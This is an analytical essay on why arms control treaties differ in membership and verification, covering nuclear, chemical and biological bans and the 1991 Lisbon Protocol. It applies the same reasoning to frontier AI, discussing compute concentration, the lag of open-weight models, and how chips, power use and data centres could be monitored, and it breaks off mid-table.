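Each member loses 1 in a group of three but gains 1 in a group of four, so four is the smallest group worth joining. But if two rivals threaten mainly each other, each one's restraint may be worth 20 to the other. Each then gains 15 from a treaty between the two, so they can sign one without waiting for anyone else.

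The same numbers show why large groups need a way to catch and punish cheats. If one state leaves the group of four and the others carry on, the leaver gains 6 instead of 1, but the other three each lose 1. They therefore have good reason to stop too, which would leave the leaver with nothing. In a group of 100, each member gains 193 and a leaver gains 198. The other 99 still gain 191 each, so a threat to abandon the treaty if one state leaves is hard to believe. A pair of rivals can make that threat credibly, provided each can see what the other is doing.

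Schelling's basic model treats all participants as identical, although it allows a large one to count as several. He also describes cases in which outsiders ruin the deal. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, whalers who hold back gain nothing from their restraint, however many of them there are. If each armed outsider took 3 off the two rivals' gain of 15 from their deal, five outsiders would wipe it out. American officials raised a similar concern when they complained that China was free to build the missiles that the INF Treaty banned.

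### Counting the states

The table gives the number of holders, capable states and parties for each treaty, though the entries for capable states are only rough indications. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* explains the change in START I's parties.

| Treaty | Holders at signature | Holders now | Capable states | Parties or signatories at the start | Parties now | Sources for the counts |
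|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | 5 admitted, 2 with very large arsenals | 9 | See NPT | 2 | Not in force | Treaty texts |
| START I (1991) | 5 admitted, 2 with very large arsenals | 9 | See NPT | 2 | Not in force; 5 parties from 1994 to 2009 | Arms Control Association |
| New START (2010) | 9 | 9 | See NPT | 2 | Not in force | Treaty text |
| NPT (1968) | 5 admitted | 9 | No agreed figure; more than 30 have explored building a bomb | 62 signed on the first day | 191 | US State Department; *Durable Institution Under Fire* |
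| CWC (1993) | At least 8, judging by later declarations | None declared | No agreed figure; inspectors had worked in 86 countries by 2013 | 130 signed in Paris | 193 | OPCW; NDTV |
| BWC (1972) | None admitted; the Soviet Union had a military programme | None admitted; the United States accuses 2 | No agreed figure; at least the large vaccine producers | 80 signed on the first day | 189 | The convention's support unit; US State Department |

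The explanation fits much of this table. The two-party treaties relied on satellites and national inspectors, while the NPT relies on the IAEA and the chemical ban on the OPCW. The OPCW also fits the prediction about control, because an accused government cannot veto a challenge inspection.

But two parties can also choose a central body. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, neither of which has ever built a nuclear bomb, set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. In an undergraduate thesis, Moheb tested whether agreements with more parties use more verification methods, and found contradictory results when comparing only those two numbers. The number of methods is a crude measure anyway, because a satellite and a team of monitors living beside a missile factory each count as one.

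### Where the numbers do not fit

The biological ban is the clearest exception. With 80 signatories on the first day, it should have had a central body. Another reason to expect one was that states could not tell whether others were complying, a problem Koremenos and colleagues illustrate with chemical and biological weapons. They add that governments are wary of central bodies and may accept very little centralisation. This is true, but the same governments later accepted the OPCW.

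The parties to the biological ban have also kept individual control, even though there are 189 of them. Any one of them can block the working group's report. Koremenos and colleagues expect large, varied groups to bundle several issues so that everyone gets something, and they warn that one disputed issue can then hold up the rest. The dispute over biological exports has held up the other issues in this way.

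Other treaties also combine many members with no inspectorate, including the ban on cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues describe how a group of governments left the stalled UN talks on these weapons in 2007, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting, so that no state had a veto. They put the number of signatories to the resulting ban at 111, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The process got many states to agree, but partly by going ahead without the states whose restraint would have mattered most.

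Schelling's model explains the biological ban better if some states can lose more than others by restraint. The United States under President Nixon gave up almost nothing by renouncing biological weapons, so it gained even if no other state did the same. Many other governments gave up even less by joining the ban. States with little to gain from cheating have little reason to accept inspections to prevent it. But the Soviet Union did want the weapons, and it evidently stood to lose a lot by actually giving them up.

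Koremenos and colleagues argue that joining an institution reveals a state's intentions only if membership is burdensome. They observed that states unwilling to accept the NPT generally refused to sign it rather than signing and cheating. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to sign, but Iraq and North Korea signed and cheated, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The number of holders also doesn't fully explain the chemical treaties. The United States and Russia held nearly all of these weapons, but the agreement they signed with each other in 1990 would have left each with a reserve. They agreed to go to zero only in a treaty open to every country. American officials had at first wanted to keep some weapons until every capable country joined, so they were evidently worried about states that could make chemical weapons as well as those that already had them. The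 two large holders could gain from deep cuts on their own, but giving up their last weapons was riskier while dozens of other countries could build some.

The number of holders also cannot explain why the terms of treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union changed, since there were always two parties. The two countries accepted no inspectors in 1972, but by 1987 they accepted resident monitors at missile factories. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* attributes such changes to domestic political upheaval, which makes a hostile government harder to predict and a closely monitored deal worth the risk.

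Having few holders does not guarantee a treaty either. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. India and Pakistan are neighbouring rivals with nuclear weapons, but no treaty limits their arsenals. India also has to consider China, so its rivalry with Pakistan is less of a two-party matter than the one between Washington and Moscow was in 1972.

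### START I goes from two parties to five

The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991, five months after the signing of START I, was a rare event that changed the number of states with a weapon on their soil without changing the weapon. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became independent with more than 3,000 strategic warheads between them and at least 3,000 shorter-range ones. Ukraine had about 1,900 of the strategic warheads, which gave it the third-largest arsenal in the world. The three states were never full holders, because Moscow kept the launch codes, but other governments feared that the three might take control of the weapons or lose some to thieves.

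Negotiators considered keeping START I as a treaty between the United States and Russia, with the three other states classed as places where the weapons were based. One reason, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, was that making the three states parties might imply that they owned the weapons, which would conflict with the NPT. The three states objected that a treaty with Russia alone would not properly recognise their independence.

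On 23 May 1992 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a compromise in Lisbon, reproduced in the State Department's *Lisbon Protocol*. The four post-Soviet states together took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations and became parties alongside the United States. Article V committed Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". Their leaders also promised, in separate letters to President Bush, to remove all nuclear weapons from their territory within seven years. They used letters because they would not accept a protocol that openly treated them differently from Russia.

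In practice, START I still had two sides. The four former Soviet republics shared one limit on their weapons and one quota of inspections in the United States, and American inspectors could use their quota anywhere in the four countries. English and Russian were the only working languages. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the five governments used the treaty's existing commission and did not create an international inspectorate.

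The additional parties slowed START I down. Russia's parliament refused to complete ratification until the other three had joined the NPT, so any of them could delay the treaty by waiting. Kazakhstan ratified START I in July 1992 and Belarus in February 1993. That November, Ukraine's parliament offered to dismantle only 42 per cent of the warheads on its territory, and asked for money and promises about its security. The United States and Russia rejected these terms, then negotiated a better offer of American aid, reactor fuel made from uranium in the warheads, and security assurances. Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994, and START I came into force the same day, 40 months after its signing. New START, which needed only two ratifications, took ten months. The last warheads left Belarus in November 1996.

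The governments behaved much as Oye's argument suggests. They saw the extra nuclear states as the problem and brought the number back down, using the bilateral treaty to deal with the missiles and the NPT to keep the three new states from becoming nuclear powers. An essay in War on the Rocks criticises the belief that only bilateral or only multilateral arms control can work, and in this case governments needed both.

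The episode has serious flaws as an experiment. The Cold War had ended, the three countries' economies were collapsing, and the United States could offer them money. They were also giving up weapons they could not launch. Their disarmament therefore doesn't show that governments could persuade an established nuclear power to disarm. The increase from two parties to five is also too small to test whether large numbers of parties require a central body.

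Ukraine's later experience may make such a deal harder to repeat. Russia, one of the countries that gave Ukraine security assurances in 1994, invaded it in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022. Oye warned that reducing the number of players usually harms those left out, and in this case the main harm fell on a country that had agreed to leave the group.

The treaties did not lose parties as the number of countries with nuclear weapons fell. START I kept its five parties until it expired. The INF Treaty also had several parties besides the United States and Russia when the United States withdrew in 2019 (Ivanova, 2026). Belarus announced that September that it would continue to observe the treaty, but its promise limited very little without the two countries that had built the missiles.

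### Which states have to be counted

A writer who chooses which states to count after the result is known can make the number fit almost any treaty. For example, the writer could count the states that held missiles to explain the missile treaties, the states able to make chemical weapons to explain the chemical ban, and the states party to the ban to explain the OPCW.

A fairer test is to decide in advance which countries' weapons could make a limit not worth keeping. For large nuclear cuts in 1991, those countries were the United States and the Soviet Union, because no other arsenal came close to theirs. For a complete ban on chemical weapons, they included every country with a sizeable chemical industry. The list can change as the cuts get deeper. Britain's and France's few hundred warheads mattered little when Washington and Moscow had 10,000 strategic warheads each, but would matter a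 great deal if those two had only 500 each.

Counted this way, the number of holders explains which countries have to join a treaty and why a treaty with many members needs a central body to check compliance. It does not explain whether governments will accept such a body or how much they will let its inspectors see. The chemical and biological bans needed nearly the same countries to join, including the same great powers, and in the 1990s many of the same governments discussed inspections for both. One difference was how much an inspector could learn from visiting a plant.

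## How far dual use explains the treaties

An inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see things that the host has good reason to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Dual use makes the trade-off worse because, if a military plant looks like a civilian one, inspectors have to examine both more closely and so learn more about whatever else goes on at each.

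### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that could build a new weapon and a rival that wants to stop it. In each round, the rival can go to war, arm itself, impose sanctions or offer to settle whatever the two states are disputing. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept any offer. It then decides whether to spend money on the weapon, with some chance of success each round. The rival may detect this work with its own spies and satellites, and monitors make detection more likely. But monitors may also give the rival information that would help it in a war.

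Without a deal, the first state keeps monitors out and tries to arm, and the rival either puts up with this or responds with a war or an arms race. A deal would spare both states the resulting losses. If spies and satellites are good enough to deter cheating, the two can agree without inspectors. The standard they must meet depends on how quickly the weapon could be ready and how far it would shift the balance of power. If they fall short, the two states need inspectors with enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather use what it learns to attack.

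Suppose that a state no longer gains from cheating once the yearly chance of detection reaches 60 per cent, and that satellites alone give a 30 per cent chance. If inspectors could raise the chance to 80 per cent before they learned anything dangerous, any level of access that gave between 60 and 80 per cent would make a deal possible. If they would learn something dangerous once the chance reached 50 per cent, no level of access would work.

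The model implies that the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. But in the model, only one state has to respond to cheating. When the IAEA caught North Korea in 1992, several governments had to agree on a response, and they could not.

The trade-off also depends on what a treaty limits. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow, and they usually hold few other military secrets. Turning their product into a warhead takes little space and resembles ordinary work with explosives, so inspectors looking for that work might have to search many military bases. This helps explain why inspectors concentrate on nuclear material. An international agency can ease the trade-off further by reporting only whether a state is complying, if both sides trust it to keep everything else secret.

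### Iraq, battleships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, explain this by the danger that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein himself. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss the risk that inspections posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off goes further than their evidence, because Iraq had hidden its biological programme for years after 1991 and Washington might have distrusted it even with full access.

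The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 are a better comparison, because the same governments were also discussing armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies could check the limits and the treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspections would have exposed how few military supplies it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The governments never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

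In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested no inspections at all. The two sides eventually agreed to station monitors at one factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, the Americans used an X-ray device to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones inside their containers without revealing much else.

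The Soviet leadership was also changing its mind. In August 1986 it discussed inspections of Soviet forces in Europe, and the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The politicians outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* cites this as evidence that Moscow had come to see the trade-off as mild. The missiles had not changed, so how much an inspection seems to threaten a state depends partly on who in the government is judging the threat, as well as on what engineers can devise.

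### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, divide dual use into two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judge it by four attributes:

- physical properties, such as the guns and armour that mark out a warship;
- development, meaning how far military and civilian versions share equipment and production methods;
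- doctrine and deployment, or how and where each version operates;
- conversion speed, or how quickly someone could turn the civilian version into a weapon.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since a cheap technology spreads more easily. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), inspectors need to see more to detect cheating, and when integration is high, they learn more about other things in the process. Together, the two measures give four predictions.

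| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Best prospects, with little need for extra monitoring | Some agreements, checked by intelligence or by restricted inspections |
| Low distinguishability | Some agreements, narrow in scope and with intrusive inspections | A "dead zone" with hardly any agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons in the modern era, splitting some into periods for a total of 29 episodes. They left out components and supporting technologies, such as engines and semiconductors. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and no treaty limits them, so including them would have inflated the support for the theory. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Only six of the 29 concern long-range rockets,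 nuclear technology, chemicals or biotechnology, and *Dual Use Deception* scores them as follows.

| Technology and period | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1944–1970 | Low | Low | Low | States rejected a freeze |
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | High | Low | Low | Treaties with various kinds of verification |
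| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | Low | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals, 1850–2020 | Low | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology, 1915–1953 | Low | Low | Low | Ban on use only |
| Biotechnology, 1953–2020 | Low | Low | High | Treaty without verification |

Nuclear technology fits the dual-use explanation well. Outsiders need to inspect civilian plants, but the plants have few other uses, and an inspector learns little about the rest of the economy or the army. Even West German officials, who feared for their nuclear industry's secrets, did not mention wider military risks in 1967. They also stood to gain from inspections, which could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

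Chemicals and modern biotechnology score the same on both measures, but the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the dead zone because they think civilian secrets mattered most there, and they group chemicals with nuclear technology because they think those secrets mattered less. The two measures therefore do not explain the difference between the treaties.

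### The missile freeze that failed in 1964

Vaynman and Volpe's best test is a single technology that changed over time. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences. Both countries then launched spacecraft on modified missiles. The Soviet Union had put Sputnik into orbit on a version of its R-7 missile, and American Atlas missiles had carried astronauts. A 1962 American intelligence estimate found that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same rockets and launch sites.

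The freeze would have left space rockets unlimited, so each side could have stockpiled them and later converted them into missiles. To prevent this, the American plan required both countries to declare their rocket factories and the planned use of each space rocket, report every launch in advance and let inspectors see the rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials also had private doubts about them, since inspections of re-entry vehicles could have revealed secrets about warheads.

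By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets looked different. Missiles sat in hardened silos, ready to launch at short notice. Space rockets had grown larger, mostly used liquid fuel and stood on well-known launch pads through days of preparation. In a 1971 estimate, intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it signed SALT I with the Soviet Union in 1972.

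The comparison is useful because it involves the same two countries and the same weapon less than a decade apart. But Coe and Vaynman credit the change to better satellites and to the decision to limit launchers, which satellites could count, instead of missiles. Vaynman co-wrote both accounts, and in the later one she and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate stressed differences between the rockets, not improvements in the satellites. The military balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers. The growing difference between missiles and space rockets probably helped, but this case cannot show that it was necessary.

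*Dual Use Deception* also examines talks on anti-satellite weapons, which failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American space shuttle in the ban. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that checking compliance with such a ban could reveal sensitive information. But in 1987 the same two governments agreed to put monitors at each other's missile factories, so general hostility cannot explain the failure. President Reagan's plans for missile defences in space may also have contributed.

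### Why only one of two similar weapons has inspectors

A good explanation of why the chemical and biological treaties differ has to account for three decisions: to leave inspectors out of the biological treaty in 1972, to include them in the chemical treaty in 1993, and to reject the biological protocol in 2001.

Vaynman and Volpe rely mainly on industry's attitude to inspections. By the 1990s chemical production was a mature and widespread technology, so competitors could learn little from an inspection. Government inspectors already checked chemical plants for safety and pollution. Biotechnology companies had newer and more valuable secrets, and they opposed inspections. This account fits the 1993 decision to include inspections in the chemical treaty and the 2001 rejection of inspections for biological weapons, but not the 1972 decision to leave them out of the biological treaty. Scientists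 developed the main technique of genetic engineering only in 1973, and the United States approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. Drug companies had secrets before then, but the biotechnology industry that Vaynman and Volpe describe hardly existed in 1972.

Governments, as well as companies, had secrets to protect. According to a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which Coe and Vaynman quote, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of biological weapons in 1991 mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. This was before the Russian visit to Pfizer that turned American drug companies against inspections, so Vaynman and Volpe seem to underestimate military secrecy. In 1984 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies also all opposed a proposal for unlimited access to American government sites,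 although Vaynman and Volpe write that the military saw few risks in chemical inspections. Managed access later eased such fears at chemical plants and military bases. It may be less useful in a biodefence laboratory, where inspectors would need to see the secret research itself.

Chemical and biological technologies also differ in their physical quantities and traces, although Vaynman and Volpe give both a low score for distinguishability. Sarin and antifreeze are both clear, colourless liquids, but a laboratory can tell them apart, and almost nobody has a civilian use for sarin. Anthrax bacteria are just as easy to identify, but vaccine manufacturers use them. Stocktaking also reveals much less about bacteria than about chemicals, because twenty doublings turn one gram of bacteria into a tonne. That would take ten hours at one doubling every half-hour, although a real factory would need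 days to grow the culture in larger and larger tanks.

This is a good reason to inspect the two industries differently, and it fits all three decisions better than industry's attitude does. But the difference is one of degree, which a score of "high" or "low" cannot show. Inspectors in Iraq exposed a biological programme by tracing tonnes of growth medium, and chemical inspectors could not find the weapons that Syria had hidden.

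The low military value of biological weapons helps to explain the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can do without inspectors if cheating offers little advantage, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons because it saw little use for them. Vaynman and Volpe think Washington assumed that Moscow shared this view, and might have rejected the treaty if it had known otherwise. That assumption was no longer credible after defectors exposed the Soviet programme, so military value does not explain why the United States still rejected inspections in 2001.

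The date of the negotiations matters too. In 1972 the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors for any weapon, but in 1987 it accepted them for both missiles and chemical weapons. Vaynman (2026) attributes such openings to upheaval inside a rival state, and argues that governments which had relied on informal understandings then choose light monitoring, while those that expect deception take a chance on intensive verification. On this account, the early 1990s should have been a good time to add inspectors to the biological treaty, because Russia was in upheaval and had just admitted to deception. But timing alone cannot explain the difference, since the United States turned down the chance in 1991 and later joined talks on a protocol but rejected the result.

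The treaties may also reflect the interests of the great powers. When the United States and the Soviet Union decided to give up their chemical weapons, both could still rely on nuclear weapons. *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) tested whether states treated one kind of weapon as a substitute for another, using data on which states had sought or held each kind. States that sought one kind tended to seek the others. But states that acquired nuclear weapons became less interested in chemical and biological ones, and some gave them up.

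The United States had nuclear weapons to replace gas and germs, which helps to explain why it could support the bans on chemical and biological weapons. This explanation fits the Soviet Union badly, because the Soviets built their secret biological programme when they already had thousands of nuclear warheads. It also cannot explain why only the chemical ban has inspectors, since nuclear weapons can replace both. American interests explain that difference better. The United States wanted chemical inspections enough to find ways to limit the risk they posed to its secrets, but in 2001 it did not think biological inspections would catch enough cheats to justify that risk. This judgement depended partly on the technology, but most other governments in the talks knew the same facts about bacteria and were ready to accept the proposed inspection protocol.

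### Problems with the scoring

The sample is small, with only twenty-nine episodes, and they are unevenly spread. Sixteen involve technologies that are widely used but easy to recognise, most of them conventional weapons such as artillery and aircraft. Only two are in the group with the best prospects for arms control, and they concern rockets and early spacecraft, which are closely related.

The scores also rely on judgement. Using the codebook in Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, researchers decide how much each attribute matters and then give a single score of high or low. Some predictions are loose enough to fit opposite results. For technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses, Vaynman and Volpe expect "modest" prospects, and they count both the failed missile freeze and the successful NPT as strong support. They claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder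 when other conditions are equal, which is reasonable but makes the theory difficult to disprove.

Treaties can also change while the dual-use scores stay the same. Vaynman and Volpe give chemicals one set of scores for 1850 to 2020, a period that includes both the Geneva Protocol, which had no inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. If those scores are right, something other than dual use must explain the change. The most likely explanations are the new Soviet attitude to inspections and the decision by both large holders of chemical weapons to give up their stockpiles.

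Technologies can also change while a treaty is in force. Smaller equipment for growing germs, which became available in the 1990s, made biological weapons plants harder to recognise from outside. Missiles and space rockets may also become harder to tell apart again, because some countries now produce them in more similar ways.

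## Who can build frontier AI, how fast it spreads and what an inspector could see

Missiles and space rockets took most of a decade to become easy to tell apart. AI changes much faster. By November 2026, anyone could freely download a model equal to one that had been among the best in the world in September. How many actors matter, and how much an inspector could learn about them, therefore depend on whether a treaty limits building a frontier model, keeping a copy of one or using one.

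### Firms and states at the frontier

Three American companies have the best public models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress and cost of AI, combines many tests into one capability score. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, three points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic took the lead on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, up from the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, in a later issue, 2026).

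The count rises to six if it includes companies slightly further behind, though the ranking depends on the test. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on its own scale, between GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Amazon's best downloadable model is about half a year behind the leaders. The best one from Z.ai, another Chinese company, is about as far behind in cybersecurity.

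All six are American or Chinese. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). A limit on building frontier models would therefore mainly need the consent of two governments, as the missile talks of 1972 did. But the American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they were discussing, whereas private companies own the AI models and make their money by selling access to them.

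### What a frontier model costs

Few organizations can afford to build frontier AI. The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data. A follower can skip many of the failed experiments once a leader has shown what works, so catching up costs much less than leading. Leading is also getting more expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the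 third quarter of 2026, and its computing bill is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The chips are even more concentrated than the companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (roughly, "The United States takes over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and widens its lead over China"). China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they are weaker, partly because of American export controls. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, a tighter bottleneck than the suppliers of centrifuge parts ever were.

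In mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre was one that Amazon had built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI puts its cost at $35 billion and its power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Liang reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction worldwide in July 2026, and that only three of the top 60 were in China.

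These giant sites have the equivalent of some 12 million H100s, only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the world total would be about 44 million. If 18 per cent of that is outside the United States and China, the other countries have the equivalent of 8 million H100s, or eleven times the computing power of New Carlisle. The estimate is rough, since some of the giant sites are unfinished and the chips have many owners. But it suggests that a lack of chips would not stop a determined group of other countries from training a frontier model.

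### How soon others catch up

Waiting for an equally good open-weight model is cheaper than building a frontier model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the wait by finding the day a public closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

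The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The gap has not closed steadily either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar averages of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

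Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best of them, performs as well as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged one of those two models, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones.

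But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. Most users have not yet installed a security fix when it is published, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3 did this without human help and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome. Uren argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that governments can no longer limit such abilities to friendly users.

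All these gaps compare public models, and they understate the true gap because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after the release, the public gap is three months, but the company had its model six months before the open one matched it. Open-model developers also hold models back, though Kimi's weights came out only twelve days after customers could first use the model. A treaty that limits what companies may build would have to cover models that no outsider has tested.

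### The falling price of a fixed capability

Suppose that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as chips get cheaper and methods improve. A capability that costs $1 billion today would then cost

$1 billion ÷ 3³ ≈ $37 million

in three years. A company with $100 million to spend could afford it in just over two years, and a university department with $10 million in a little over four.

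The threefold rate is an assumption. Epoch AI has instead measured the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance, which has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, an attack like the one on Firefox would fall from $1,000 to about $110 in a year. Running a model of a given ability also takes less specialized equipment over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

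Meanwhile, the cost of the largest training run has risen tenfold since 2023, roughly doubling each year. If that continued, and the cost of a given capability kept falling at its current rate, a frontier run would cost $8 billion in three years, while $37 million would buy what $1 billion buys today. Many developers could then afford to match today's frontier models, though few could afford to train the newest ones.

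The number of capable AI actors therefore depends on what a treaty is meant to prevent. If two governments mainly fear that the other will get ahead, as Washington and Moscow did, only the few actors at the frontier matter. If they fear a particular ability, such as help with designing a virus, the number of capable actors grows every year, even if a treaty stops the frontier from moving. This problem has always been less acute for nuclear weapons, because a bomb still requires kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as it did in 1945.

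### Seeing chips, power and buildings

A large training run leaves plenty of evidence outside the building. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which assesses 20 ways of monitoring AI hardware, the computer scientist Ansari explains that governments favour controls on computing power because they can detect it, measure it and deny it to others. All three are hard to do with an algorithm.

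Electricity use is the easiest sign to detect. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which nobody would notice from outside. The New Carlisle site can draw more than 7,000 times as much. A site of that size needs its own power lines and cooling plant, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives twelve months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre, though one company finished a frontier data centre in about four. Satellites would have plenty of chances to photograph a site during either construction period, as they did with missile silos.

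But a power meter cannot show what the chips are calculating. Climate simulations and answering millions of customers' questions also use a lot of electricity for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often a method based on power alone would raise a false alarm.

Customs records can help track the chips themselves. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz concludes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that smuggling could explain the difference. As when the IAEA matches nuclear shipments, a mismatch shows investigators where to look but does not prove that anyone cheated.

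Chips have no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, but it is easy to work out roughly what the missing ones could do. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, so $3 billion would buy the equivalent of 60,000. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The missing chips could repeat it in

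5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (60,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 21 million seconds

or about eight months, if one owner had them all in one place. New Carlisle could do it in three weeks. A gap in the trade figures of two countries may therefore hide enough chips for one very large training run every eight months, although newer models have probably used more computation than Grok 4.

An inspector could learn much more inside a data centre. Operators already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, because they need this for billing. Software that reads power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators were not trying to hide the training. Nobody has systematically tested the software against a company that disguises its work, and it becomes less accurate when a customer splits a run between several operators.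 Even a perfect version would show only that someone was training a model, not whether the model was for military or commercial use.

### AI on the two measures of dual use

Distinguishability (how easy it is to tell military from civilian use) and integration (how widely a technology is used) differ from one stage of a model's life cycle to the next.

| Stage | Distinguishability | Integration | What an outsider can observe |
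|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Low | Low for the run, high for the data centre around it | Chips, power and buildings |
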